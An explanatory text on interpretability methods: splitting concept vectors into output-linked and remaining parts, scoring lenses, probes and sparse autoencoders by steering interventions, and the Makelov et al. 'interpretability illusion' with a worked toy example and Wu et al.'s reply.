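A vector for a concept may contain one part that affects the model's words and a larger part that doesn't. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues separated these parts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the resulting vector using up to 16 directions from the Jacobian lens, which are computed from an activation's average effect on the output. The approximation was the first part, and the remainder was the second.

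The output-linked part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. To compare the parts, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped the chosen item for one that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the top five.

| Directions swapped | Successful swaps |
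|---|---|
| The lens's own direction for each item | 88% |
| Output-linked part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vector | 5% |

Some of the 5% success rate might have come from later layers converting the rest of the vector back into output-linked form. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swaps while holding the vector's components along the relevant lens directions at their original values throughout the model. The success rate fell to zero.

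The test measured verbal report, which favours directions chosen for their effect on words. The model could still use the other 93% for tasks that don't require naming the concept.

The 59% also doesn't measure how much the output-linked part contributes in an ordinary run, because Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Rescaling therefore enlarged it nearly four times relative to the remainder. Equal sizes allow a fair comparison of the directions, but they don't reproduce the strengths at which the model normally uses them.

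### Scoring lenses, probes and autoencoders by intervention

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used intervention to compare the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They chose ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them, like "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

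Each method had to turn an activation into readable scores, change the score for one topic, and turn the scores back into an activation. For the logit lens, the scores are the logits, and Bhalla and colleagues turned them back with an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix because it has no exact one. For a probe, they added its weight vector to the activation. They judged success by whether the model's text referred to the topic, and had Llama 3.1 8B grade how coherent the text was.

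Setting α = 10 may barely change the output with one method and ruin it with another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared the methods by how far each moved the activation relative to the activation's length. They also included two simpler baselines: ordinary steering vectors and a prompt that asked for the topic.

The lenses did better than probes and autoencoders on these topics, and the logit lens was generally best. No method worked equally well for all topics and models. Interventions strong enough to succeed often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned features that only correlate with the topic, and that many autoencoder features were mislabeled.

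The comparison favors the lenses, as the test of concept vectors did, because each topic is a word or short phrase, success means that it appears in the text, and a lens direction is defined by its effect on a token. The probes were also at a disadvantage because the comparison added their weights, and adding the activation pattern or the difference of class means would have been a stronger test. The results support using output directions to make a model mention something, but they don't show that lenses are better at finding properties such as tense, which a model can use without naming.

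### When an intervention creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out in 2023 that swapping activations along a direction can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The direction can combine a part that carries the property but has no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally inactive. The swap then activates the inactive part, which changes the output.

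For example, suppose a small network's activation is (x, 0, x), where x is +1 or −1, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Later layers don't use the first number. The second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third number and equals x.

Now take the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third number altogether. Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and copies in the projection onto this direction from a run with x = −1:

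| | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Other run, x = −1 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Original run after copying the projection | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Original run after removing the projection | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Copying the projection reverses the output, exactly as changing x would. Removing it sets the output to 0, including when x is −1. By either test the network appears to use (1, 1, 0), although it normally computes its output from the third number alone. Testing random directions too wouldn't necessarily expose the error, since few of them would combine the first two numbers in this way.

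Testing the two numbers separately does expose it. Copying only the first has no effect because later layers don't use it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. The altered activation is also suspicious because its second number is −1, which never occurs in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, in recalling facts and in choosing between two names in a sentence. For the task with names, they also gave an example of a swap they considered sound, at a place where earlier work on the model's mechanism had already located the relevant information.

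In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed the definition of an illusion. They showed that explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable can also meet it, so a test based on the definition would reject some good explanations. They also argued that the illusions in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Dormant pathways are still possible, but the reply gives reason to doubt how often they mislead researchers in practice and whether the proposed test can identify them.

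The risk depends on how the researcher found the direction. A search for a direction that makes a swap succeed can find (1, 1, 0), because swapping along it works perfectly. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights would give no weight to the second number, which never varies, and equal weight to the first and third. Removing the probe's direction would delete x from both, and the output would fall to 0 because it depends on the third number. The test wouldn't show that the first number played no part.
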